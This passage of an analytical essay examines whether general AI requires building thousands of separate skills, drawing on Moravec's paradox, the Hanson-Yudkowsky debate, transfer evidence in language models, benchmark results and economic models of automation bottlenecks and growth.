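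People inherit much less of the finished circuit. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes and the information in the brain's connections at about 100 terabytes, a quarter of a million times more. The genome can't hold all that information, so evolution must mostly have supplied a good design for learning. A teenager starts driving lessons with that design and some sixteen years of watching things move.

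We shouldn't put too much weight on how long a skill took to evolve, though, because natural selection is slow. Erdil notes that even antibiotic resistance, which is extremely valuable to bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to become common in a laboratory. Engineers can aim at a target, and they matched people at some visual tasks within a few decades. So a skill isn't necessarily easy to build because a tiny brain can perform it, or slow to build because it took a billion years to evolve.

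The animals also don't do what a driver does. Moravec writes that insects "routinely take lethal risks", and a colony can survive losing a few ants. But factory customers rejected mobile robots that rolled over an employee's foot or got stuck in a corner after a month of perfect work. A driver in a town must also guess whether a cyclist is about to turn and whether a pedestrian at the kerb has noticed the car. The human brain is the only natural example of something that can do that part of driving, and nobody knows how much of it a driver needs.

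### Hard skills that are not physical

Moravec thought some mental skills were hard for machines too. His 1998 landscape has social interaction on the peaks beside locomotion. In his Edge essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he treated programs that proved theorems or played chess as isolated successes and called computers "shallow bowls" compared with the human mind.

Narayanan thinks the more useful distinction is between closed and open domains. Moravec admired STRIPS, a program from around 1970 that planned how a robot could push blocks around in a world of clean walls and a few large, smooth objects. Such programs do well when someone can state all the rules in advance, as in chess, but fail easily elsewhere.

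Lawyers and scientists need common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox itself. Feedback is also poor in these fields. A chess program can play millions of games and learn the result of each one immediately, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. In January 2026, Narayanan considered expert reasoning in such fields still very much unsolved, though this is the part of his case most likely to become outdated.

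On this account, an arm that picks known parts out of a fixed bin is more like a chess program than like a self-driving car, though both the arm and the car do physical work. *Metis AI* (2026) likewise argues that the most important boundary lies within digital work. Its example is an oncologist who views the same scans and test results on the same screen as an AI classifier. According to the paper, AI cannot do the oncologist's task, which is as hard to automate as surgery. The paper attributes this to the practical knowledge of people and circumstances that the work requires, and to the institutions around it. If that is right, machines could master driving before they can replace the oncologist, even if driving is far harder than chess or algebra.

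## The case that one learning system acquires many skills together

People use skills they already have to learn new ones. Someone who can read, count and handle tools already has much of what they need to become a baker or a bookkeeper. If machines can learn like that, the first few skills might take most of the work and the thousandth very little. Estimating the work one skill at a time, whether they all take about the same amount or one takes more than a thousand others, assumes that engineers have to produce each skill separately.

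### Many tools or a few general mechanisms

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, have argued about this since late 2008. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide to the exchange, they began on the blog Overcoming Bias and debated live in 2011. Their main subject was "foom", their word for a single AI system rapidly outgrowing the rest of the world. Their disagreement about it depends largely on their different views of what general ability consists of.

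In his 2016 post *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson defines general AI as software with near-human competence at almost all the mental tasks that matter to an economy. He thinks this range is more like a nation's abilities than a firm's. A small, secretive team can sometimes transform one product, but a nation improves through many small innovations, most of which come from detailed practice rather than theory. Similarly, an operating system needs a much larger team than a simple program and depends less on any one clever idea. Hanson therefore expects general AI to come from many teams that share their tools. He considers a program that plays Go about as broad as an ordinary software product.

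A broad system can use the same tools for many jobs, as a carpenter uses a saw, a drill and a level to make either a wardrobe or a staircase. But someone still has to work out how to combine the tools for each job. In Hanson's experience of software, the combinations become so complicated that managing them is the main difficulty, so on his view breadth is hard to achieve even when the individual tools are easy to build.

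In a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rob Bensinger, who largely shares Yudkowsky's view, pointed out that people do biochemistry, materials science and particle physics, although none of these existed while humans were evolving. Evolution therefore can't have supplied a separate mechanism for each. Whatever allows people to do one presumably allows them to do the others, so a machine that had it would become capable of many sciences together.

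Jaan Tallinn, an investor who took part in the same discussion, summarised the two explanations of how humans came to have such broad abilities. One is that evolution "stumbled upon the core of general reasoning". The other is that human brains passed a threshold that let culture accumulate, and that culture, more than any individual brain, made spaceships possible. If the second is right, much of human breadth consists of knowledge that took centuries to gather. A machine would need to absorb that knowledge, though it might do so much faster than people produced it.

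Even with a general learning mechanism, some skills may not be as easy to learn as others. *General Intelligence*, an introductory article, makes Moravec's point about human learners, who find walking easier to learn than calculus.

### What a Go program proved

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, a version of its Go program that learned without studying human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took it as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Earlier versions had used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, with no hand-designed features, and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. It did this without the tactics that human players had worked out over centuries. Yudkowsky thought this accumulated knowledge was what Hanson expected to prevent rapid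 progress.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Programmers already had others, such as sorting and linear regression, which had long been superhuman at their tasks without bringing general AI much closer. He expected people to find more, but doubted that any would be the last one needed for general AI.

Hanson's argument is stronger in this exchange, because AlphaGo Zero showed only that a learning method could be general, not that a single trained system could be. The trained program could play only Go. When DeepMind applied a similar method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, its engineers no longer had to supply expert knowledge of each game, but they still had to train a new network for each. Go is also as convenient to practise as chess, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that it is a closed system and that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI".

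According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson might change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important feature of their design. Either would make it more plausible that a few mechanisms account for most of what an intelligent system can do.

### A guess about cars

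If one system acquires many skills together, driving doesn't have to come early. In late 2021, as one reader quoted him, Yudkowsky "very tentatively" guessed that AGI would "kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized". The reader proposed a bet that at least a month would pass between the first Level 5 car on the road and the end of humanity. Yudkowsky answered that once people could buy a self-driving car, his model implied "very little about remaining timeline from there".

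Yudkowsky's guess doesn't contradict the inclusion argument, because general AI could be capable of driving long before anyone sold a car that used it. Whether he guessed right depends on what counts as commercial self-driving. If Waymo's taxis count, he was wrong. His answer to the reader suggests that he meant a car people could buy, in which case the question is still open. He called the guess very tentative, so it is weak evidence about the order of events. It mainly shows that his picture of general AI depends little on solving narrow problems first.

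### How one network gets many skills

Language models offer better evidence than Go programs, because a single network holds all of a model's skills. Developers make one in roughly this way:

1. They collect text on almost everything that people write about and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. They give the network a passage and have it assign a probability to every token that might come next.
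3. They score the prediction with a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If *p* was 0.5 the penalty is about 0.7, and if it was 0.01 the penalty is about 4.6.
4. An algorithm calculates how each of the network's billions of internal numbers affected the penalty, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it.
5. The process repeats over trillions of tokens. This is pretraining.
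6. The developers then train the network further on narrower material, such as answers to instructions and problems with checkable solutions.

The single goal of predicting text rewards thousands of skills, in proportion to how much they help and how often they come up, even though nothing in the first five steps mentions a particular skill. A network that can add will predict the next token of a worked sum better than one that can't. Knowing some grammar helps it predict the text of a French newspaper, and knowing roughly how much flour a cake needs helps it predict a recipe.

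The network also has to use the same internal numbers for every kind of passage. If it learns to track who is holding the keys in a story, it may be able to use the same method to track a variable in a computer program. This is called transfer, an improvement in one skill that comes from training on another.

A simple model shows what transfer could do to the cost of breadth. Suppose that building an average skill from scratch costs *c*, that broad pretraining costs *F*, and that transfer then saves a fraction *s* of the cost of each skill. The costs of *n* skills are:

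**built separately: n × c**

**built on shared training: F + n × (1 − s) × c**

As an invented example, suppose that each skill costs 10 to build separately, and that shared training costs 1,000 up front but cuts the cost of each skill by 90%. A thousand skills would then cost 10,000 separately but 2,000 with shared training, while fifty skills would cost 500 separately and 1,050 with shared training. Shared training becomes cheaper above about 111 skills. It might therefore make sense to build a driving system by itself if that is all someone wants, but multiplying its cost by a thousand would overestimate the cost of building a thousand skills together.

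The result depends on *s*, which varies from skill to skill. Reading may save a machine most of the work of learning to write contracts but very little of the work of learning to tighten a pipe. If a required skill gains nothing from the shared training, learning it takes as much work as it would alone, however little work the other skills now take. The model also leaves out cases where *s* is negative, meaning that broad training makes a skill harder to learn.

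The success of language models counts against a strict version of the many-tools picture. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, working from memory, says Hanson's model predicted that deep learning couldn't work because intelligence would need "lots of custom engineering for different skills". Hanson's own posts allow for general tools. But language models can translate, summarize and program without a separate engineering project for each skill, so anyone who did expect to need one has been wrong about a wide range of mental work.

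Language models also fit Yudkowsky's picture only partly. AlphaGo Zero learned without human knowledge, whereas language models get most of their breadth from it. Their training text is the accumulated knowledge that matters most under the cultural explanation. The last stage of their training also includes much work on particular skills, such as writing code. So how easily a model gains another skill may depend on whether people have already written that skill down, and they have written far more about contract law than about how a tight pipe joint feels.

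### The common factor in test scores

If models acquire skills together, those that are good at one thing should be good at others. Researchers test this by putting scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could reproduce most of the differences in the table. If one number per model is nearly enough to do this, the scores have a strong common factor.

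In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance in scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024) tested 591 models on 12 tests in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, and again found that models that scored well on one test tended to score well on the others. They left open whether this reflected something like intelligence or something closer to learned achievement.

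In a smaller study, *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors described the scores better than one. They interpreted these factors as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, which is the basic ability to predict text. Three is still far fewer than 27, so both results suggest that models don't acquire each skill independently.

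Neither result shows that learning one skill helps with another. If a school tested all its pupils, aged five to sixteen, on reading, long jump and piano, the older ones would do better at all three. One factor, mostly age, would explain much of the variation, but this wouldn't show that practising long jump improves reading.

For language models, the equivalent of age is scale. A developer with a larger budget usually trains a bigger network on more text, which improves nearly every score at once. Suppose a company built a hundred separate programs, sold them as one product and doubled the budget for each of them every year. Scores from the yearly versions would have a very strong common factor, although no program had learned anything from another. Customers would see a general system improving, but the company would have paid for all hundred programs and saved nothing from the product's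 breadth.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), reports that one component explained roughly 80% of the variation in standard test scores across around a hundred public models. Within a family of similar models, such measures of ability rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computation into ability. In Ilić's data, the correlation between the common factor and model size was only about 0.5, but size leaves out the amount and quality of training data, which developers also improve as their budgets grow.

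Many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few original models, so a thousand entries amount to far fewer than a thousand independent cases. The tests in these studies are also nearly all written, so a common factor in reading, mathematics and general knowledge can't show that skill at driving or plumbing would improve with them.

### Whether training on one thing helps with another

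To measure transfer, researchers have to change the training and see how other skills change. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) did this by training models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on text alone or on various mixtures of text and code. Compared with text alone, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, scores on tests of world knowledge by up to 4.2%, and programming performance twelvefold.

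That is real transfer, and it is somewhat surprising because programs contain few facts about the world. But training on code improved the models' other skills a little and their coding enormously. These models were small even by 2024 standards, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones. Still, a developer who wanted a model that programs well would clearly have been unwise to leave code out of the training data and rely on transfer from prose.

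Training a system on many different tasks can make it worse at each, as some critics argue. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained networks of a fixed size on between 7 and 100 languages. At first, languages with little text improved when related languages were added. As the number kept rising, the languages competed for the network's limited capacity, and average accuracy on a test of language understanding fell from about 72% to 68%. Using a larger network reduced the problem. Negative transfer of this kind increases the computation a broad system needs, but it doesn't make such a system impossible.

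A more recent study suggests that the method of training can matter as much as the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas. The researchers then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Copies that imitated worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities, while copies rewarded for reaching correct answers on their own kept those abilities and also improved in other areas.

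The subject was the same in both cases, so nobody can tell whether one skill will help or harm another just by looking at the two skills. Better training methods can raise *s* in the cost model, so it isn't a fixed property of a pair of skills. The evidence so far supports modest transfer between kinds of mental work, with losses when the training is careless or the network is too small. It doesn't support a figure like the 90% in the example above for skills in general.

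### Breadth without depth

A system can also attempt many tasks without doing them well. Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed this with regard to GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought it might already talk about advanced science better than a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. He suggested giving such people an economics textbook for a month, then asking them and GPT-3 the same questions about inflation and prices.

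Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 had "a real breadth advantage" in some areas, but said that this breadth "doesn't add up because it lacks the depth" of even a person at the 10th percentile. He thought many such people could learn to multiply six-digit numbers if someone paid them well enough, and would then easily beat GPT-3. He counted the model as some evidence for the view that scaling would lead to general AI, but not enough to convince him that a much larger version would match a human.

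The best-known defender of a few general mechanisms didn't think that language models had them. A mechanism of general reasoning could exist, and make it easy to build a system with many skills, even if predicting text at sufficient scale doesn't produce that mechanism.

Depth of ability has improved a great deal since GPT-3, and GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Yet both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. More of the same training had improved most abilities but not that one, which counts against the view that all skills develop together.

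### The teenager who learns to drive

Self-driving companies have collected far more driving data than a teenager gets in a few dozen hours of lessons, yet they still restrict where their cars can go. Some people conclude that existing machines lack something important to human learning. If so, breadth remains hard to achieve, because a machine that needs millions of examples for each skill will run out of examples with many skills still unlearned.

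The usual reply is that the teenager's driving lessons come at the end of a much longer education. By sixteen she has spent perhaps 80,000 waking hours watching objects move, judging distances, guessing what other people will do and learning what happens when things collide. Fifty hours of lessons would be less than a thousandth of that. Her childhood is like an AI model's pretraining and the lessons are like fine-tuning, so a fair comparison would use a machine that also had broad training before it learned to drive.

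This reply is right about the lessons, and it supports the case that one system can add many skills with little extra training. The teenager learned almost nothing about clutches or roundabouts in her earlier years, but what she did learn made driving easy to pick up. It will also make it easier to learn cycling, cooking and carrying a sofa down a staircase. Humans are the best proof that *s* can be large for physical skills as well as mental ones.

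Machines seem to learn language less efficiently than children do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is usually shorter than a word, but the models still had more than 100,000 times as much language. The child also had sight, touch and whatever evolution built in, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap in the amount of language remains.

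People who make the childhood reply sometimes accept this. One of them, in an online exchange about self-driving, guessed there was a 60% chance that a scaled-up version of an existing learning method could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, or 350 times as long as fifty hours of lessons. By the same guess, the system would need over a thousand times the memory of the computers in current Teslas, so researchers might find a method that learns to drive quickly but be unable to fit the result into a car.

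### Learning unfamiliar games

The argument about childhood is hard to settle because nobody can give a person and a machine the same past. A test can partly avoid this problem by using tasks that are new to both. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tries to do this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. Scores depend on how efficiently the player does this compared with people, so trying everything at random scores poorly.

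People can solve all the environments, but AI systems made almost no progress on them at release. The best score in the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, and on 3 September it reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores come from the same model run in two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the model each new screen, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can still consult. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. It scored 99.9% in the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model can still consult. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation treats the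 lower score as the one to compare with other models' scores and says it isn't claiming that Astra is general AI.

The 62.7% score is clearly the right one for comparing models, but the higher score is also relevant to what people can build, since a customer gets the model and its software together. A person playing one of these games remembers what happened ten moves ago without special equipment, so it seems reasonable to let a machine have some substitute for that memory. Still, the 37-point gap between the scores supports Hanson a little, because a good part of the performance on this test came from engineering around the general learner.

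The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about half a year makes it hard to argue that language models can only repeat what they have seen. The foundation does not release the scored environments publicly, so developers can't simply train on the answers. They can still practise on similar games, which is the kind of shortcut Chollet warns about.

Players also have quite little to learn in these games. The screen shows everything, the controls are few, and a wrong move does no harm. A system that can pick up a new game in a few minutes may well pick up an unfamiliar spreadsheet just as fast. It is much less certain that it could learn to drive that way, because other road users don't wait for its next move, and it can't try the controls at random to find out what they do.

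## How the number of skills and their difficulty combine

Suppose machines learn most office skills quickly and together, while driving and plumbing stay hard. To predict when general AI will arrive, we would still need to know when machines will master each skill and how those dates combine. Depending on how they combine, the number of skills can matter a great deal or hardly at all.

### Maximum, sum and percentile

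If general AI needs every skill on a list, and different groups work on all of them at once, it arrives with the last skill:

**date of general AI = latest of the skills' dates**

The inclusion argument extends from driving to every skill on the list. A single very hard skill can delay general AI by decades, but adding a hundred easy ones may not delay it at all.

If a single group works through the list one skill at a time, the times add up:

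**time to general AI = sum of the times that the skills take**

If skills are built one after another, twice as many average skills take twice as long, as the skill-counting argument suggests. Costs often add up even when the skills are built at the same time, because someone has to pay for the work on each one. So a longer list of skills can make general AI more expensive without delaying it.

Real research falls somewhere between the two. Suppose that 999 skills take one team two years each, and that one more skill takes 30 years however many teams work on it. Ten teams would need just over 200 years to finish them all. A hundred teams could finish the 999 easier skills in about 20 years, but the hard one would still take 30, even with a thousand teams. The number of skills therefore matters more than the difficulty of the hardest one only while researchers are scarce.

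Many definitions of general AI require only "nearly all" skills. If 95% is enough, general AI arrives once AI has mastered 95% of the skills on the list, and the length of the list barely affects that date. Similarly, the tallest of 10,000 adults is usually taller than the tallest of 100, but the height that 95% of adults fall below is about the same in both groups.

### An illustration with invented dates

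The numbers below are made up to show how much each assumption matters. Suppose each skill's arrival date follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 20 years from now and a standard deviation of 5 years, so about two-thirds of skills arrive between years 15 and 25. Suppose the dates are also independent, meaning that knowing one skill is delayed doesn't change the odds for the others.

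The last skill is then expected to arrive after 20 + 5 × *m* years, where *m* is the expected largest value when one number is drawn from a standard bell curve for each skill. For 100 skills, *m* is about 2.51, which gives 32.5 years. For 10,000 skills, *m* is about 3.85, which gives 39.3 years, so having a hundred times as many skills adds less than seven years.

Skills probably aren't independent. More money or a better learning method could speed up many of them together, and the strong common factor in language models' test scores also suggests some dependence, at least among written skills. To include this, let each date be

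**20 + 5 × (√0.8 × C + √0.2 × U)**

where C is one random draw shared by every skill and U is a separate draw for each. Any two dates then have a correlation of 0.8. Because C moves all the dates together, only the U part spreads them out, and the last skill comes much sooner after the average one.

| Skill dates, all with a mean of 20 years | Last of 100 skills | Last of 10,000 skills | 95th-percentile skill |
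|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | 32.5 | 39.3 | 28.2 |
| Normal, correlation 0.8 | 25.6 | 28.6 | 23.7 |
| Exponential, independent | 104 | 196 | 60 |
| Exponential starting at year 15, independent | 41 | 64 | 30 |

If driving is a typical skill on the list, it is expected to take 20 years in every row. If the dates for 10,000 skills are independent and normally distributed, general AI would arrive about 19 years after driving on average, but the gap would be less than nine years if the dates are correlated. Breadth delays general AI in both cases, but by far less than 10,000 times the wait for driving.

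The correlation between the dates also determines how much a delay in driving should change our forecast for other skills. If driving takes 30 years instead of 20 and the dates are independent, the last of 10,000 skills is still expected at 39.3 years. With a correlation of 0.8, that expected date rises from 28.6 to about 36.6 years, because whatever delayed driving has probably delayed other skills too.

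The same assumption has an even larger effect on probabilities. Each skill has a 97.7% chance of arriving by year 30. If 100 skills are independent, the chance that all of them have arrived by then is 0.977^100, or about 10%. With correlated dates, it is about 83%. Anyone who multiplies many probabilities, as one published forecast of general AI does, therefore has to be careful about how the events depend on each other.

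Now add one skill that will certainly take 45 years. The chance that any of the 10,000 independent skills takes longer is about 0.3%, so the added skill almost always determines the date, and the others don't change the 95th percentile. Someone who thinks plumbing is like this should expect a very late date for general AI that includes plumbing, and shouldn't care much whether the rest of the list has 100 skills or 10,000.

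### The shape of the tail

Very late skills are extremely rare under the bell curve but not under an exponential distribution, which describes events that are equally likely to happen in any year, however long people have already waited. With a mean of 20 years, half the skills arrive within about 14 years, but one in twenty takes more than 60. The last of 100 skills arrives after about 104 years on average, and the last of 10,000 after about 196. The skill that takes 45 years is no longer unusual, because about a tenth of all skills take longer.

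Part of this difference comes from spread, since an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 also has a standard deviation of 20. The last row of the table matches the bell curve's mean and standard deviation by starting the exponential at year 15, with an average further wait of five years. The 95th-percentile skill then arrives at year 30, close to the bell curve's 28.2, but the last of 10,000 skills arrives at year 64 instead of 39.3. Two people could therefore agree about when almost every skill will arrive and still disagree by decades about the last one.

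Economists have a similar disagreement about human work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them, and assume that the limit of what machines can do rises exponentially. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, task complexity follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail with no upper end. Machines then take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period, as in the exponential dates above. Because the model has a continuous range of tasks instead of a finite list, machines never take over all of them.

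If task complexity has an upper limit, automation eventually covers every task. Korinek and Suh simulate one scenario in which this takes 20 years and another in which it takes five. They consider a limit because the human brain has finite computing power, so nothing people do can require an unlimited amount.

That is a good reason to think the tail ends somewhere, but we can't infer from it how soon. A limit on computation also doesn't limit the time needed to gather data or discover a method. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model automation that depends on data, and find that even when machines eventually take over every task, the share left to people shrinks as a power law in time, which is slower than exponential decline. For example, if the share falls to a tenth of its previous value whenever the elapsed time grows tenfold, going from 10% left to 1% left takes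 nine times as long as it took to reach 10%.

### What counts as one skill

All these calculations take the number of skills as given, but that number depends on how finely people divide them. People could split driving into several hundred skills without changing anything about cars or roads.

Dividing a skill into parts can easily change a careless forecast, though. Suppose someone expects driving in 20 years, divides it into 100 parts, and gives each part the same independent bell curve they used for driving as a whole. Their expected date for driving then moves to 32.5 years. The division shouldn't change that date, so independent parts must each be expected earlier than the whole. If there is a 50% chance of driving by year 20, each of the 100 independent parts must have a 99.3% chance of arriving by then. That figure could be lower if the parts are dependent.

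Adding up the time each step takes raises the same problem, but it is easier to solve. If a 20-year project has 100 equal steps, each step takes a fifth of a year, not the full 20 years.

The percentile barely depends on the number of skills, but it does depend on how people divide them. If driving is a single entry on a list of 1,000 skills, a machine that can't drive could still have 99.9% of the list. If driving is split into 200 entries, the list grows to 1,199 and the same machine lacks almost 17% of it, so it fails a 95% test although its abilities haven't changed.

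One possible rule is to divide work into the smallest possible pieces, which Korinek and Suh call "atomistic" tasks. The official American list of occupations gives "teach theories, principles, and methods of economics" as a single task, but Korinek and Suh divide it into planning the course, recalling theories, preparing slides, understanding students' questions, marking problem sets, recognising emotions on students' faces and more. They argue that new kinds of work, such as writing prompts for AI systems, only recombine old atomistic tasks. If so, a thousand jobs might share a fairly small set of underlying abilities, and adding another job could require no new ones. But nobody has a complete list of atomistic tasks, and it isn't obvious where to stop dividing. Combining the tasks can also be difficult, as Hanson found with software.

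Researchers who need a number have to use a rougher measure. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, had ChatGPT list essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. For car manufacturing, they asked for 100 tasks, gave "engine assembly" and "windshield installation" as examples, and gave every task equal weight in the total. Engine assembly could just as reasonably have been split into thirty tasks. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation is half what ChatGPT reported, their lower bound on how much faster machines have improved than workers in the American private business sector since 1950 falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

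Counting jobs instead of tasks is also an unreliable way to measure machines' skills. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that AI can lead firms to divide work differently among jobs without automating any of it. The number of jobs that people still do could therefore rise or fall while machines' skills stay the same.

The claim that "driving is one skill among thousands" includes no rule for dividing skills and no estimate of how much the dates when AI will master them depend on each other. Without both, we can infer little about those dates from the number of skills.

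### Davidson's model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, considers the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020 instead of counting tasks. Splitting driving into 200 parts therefore makes no difference, because the parts together have the same value as the whole. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they treated them as a priority. Cognitive tasks include the mental part of manual work, such as a plumber's judgement, but not the physical movements.

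The model links the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform to effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI would need 10³² FLOP (arithmetic operations) of training to perform 20% of cognitive tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP to perform all of them. General AI would therefore need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could perform 20% of the tasks.

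He chose 20% as the starting point rather than 5% partly because, he writes, AI could reach 5% through "a few one-off wins" such as automating driving. In this model, automating driving might be valuable but provide little evidence of how close AI is to doing everything else.

Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the 10,000-fold gap is thin, and he considers anything from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold plausible. Trends in language-model tests suggested a gap of about 100,000-fold, while comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested about 100-fold. If some tasks require training on work that takes months and others only on work that takes seconds, the gap could exceed 100,000-fold.

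In a simple estimate, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, which closes a 10,000-fold gap in eight years. A more detailed simulation gives about 12 years if AI doesn't help with research, and about five if it does. When Davidson ran the simulation thousands of times with different assumptions, the median was about three years. A tenth of the runs came in below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

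This is a maximum model, so general AI arrives when there is enough compute for the most demanding task, regardless of the number of tasks. The dates for all tasks depend on the same growing supply of compute. Unlike the simpler maximum model, this one implies that if the requirement for general AI stays fixed, a wider gap between the compute needed for 20% of tasks and for 100% brings general AI sooner. This is because AI can do the first 20% of tasks earlier, and some of those tasks help improve chips and algorithms. The dates of later skills therefore depend on which skills come first, and a machine that learns programming early may bring the other dates forward more than one that learns driving early.

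Davidson's model is weaker for skills like driving, which may need something other than more compute. Davidson lists among its limitations that it leaves out data and training environments. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* points out that the model assumes a large enough training run guarantees full automation. If a skill needs millions of hours of experience on real roads, or a robot hand that nobody has built, more compute may shorten the wait but not be enough on its own. The model is then reasonable for estimating how quickly most mental skills might follow one another, but poor for estimating when the last skill will arrive.

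### When one skill is missing

If the definition of general AI requires every skill, general AI arrives only when machines master the last one. Whether that skill also holds back the economic effects depends on how the tasks in a job combine. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, covers work in which every step has to go well. The economist Alex Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that small improvements at each step multiply. If a product needs 100 independent steps and a machine gets each one right 99% of the time, only about 37% of the products come out right. At 99.9% per step, about 90% do. A machine that can't do one of the steps at all can't finish any products by itself, however good it is at the other 99.

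A person can usually do the missing step. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks. When machines take over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Because the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others, the worker's pay can rise. They conclude that common measures of exposure to AI, which add up the risk task by task, will overstate how many people lose their jobs.

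The gains from AI also depend on whether the steps it can do are next to each other, as Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. If AI can do five consecutive steps out of ten, a person can hand over the work once and take it back once. If the five steps instead alternate with human ones, the work has to change hands after every step, so AI saves much less time.

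For the whole economy, Jones and Tonetti use a softer version of the same idea, called a weak-link model. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited amounts of some tasks still produce a limited total. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of spending, and nothing else changes, output becomes larger by a factor of

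**(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))**

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. If machines became infinitely productive at mental work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by 50% with σ at 0.5. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it would rise by less than 20%.

They also consider machines that are infinitely good at 95% of all tasks but can never do the other 5%. Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives about 3.6 times the original output. If all the workers no longer needed elsewhere could move to the remaining 5%, those tasks would have 20 times as many people and output would be about 72 times the original.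 That larger gain depends on people learning to do very different jobs well, such as accountants becoming electricians. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

Davidson assumes weaker bottlenecks, equivalent to a σ of about 0.67, and lets people move to other tasks. If AI takes over half of all tasks, his formula multiplies output by between two and eight, depending on how much AI labour is available. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the upper figure would be about 2.7. *GATE (2025)*, a later automation model from Epoch AI, also represents these bottlenecks with a single constant. Its developers call this "quite simplified" because the real relationships vary and change over time.

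The choice of σ explains only part of the disagreement about growth. The pace of automation matters as well. When Jones and Tonetti assume that it continues its historical pattern, American income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. It makes almost no difference for about 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or leave 3% of them to people forever. When they assume that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite in the model before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income is a sign that the equations have stopped describing a real economy.)

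In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor disputes even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than they allow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that fully automating software research, with only 5% automation elsewhere, produces explosive growth within six years in a simple simulation. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough, which assumes the hard tasks won't stay hard for long.

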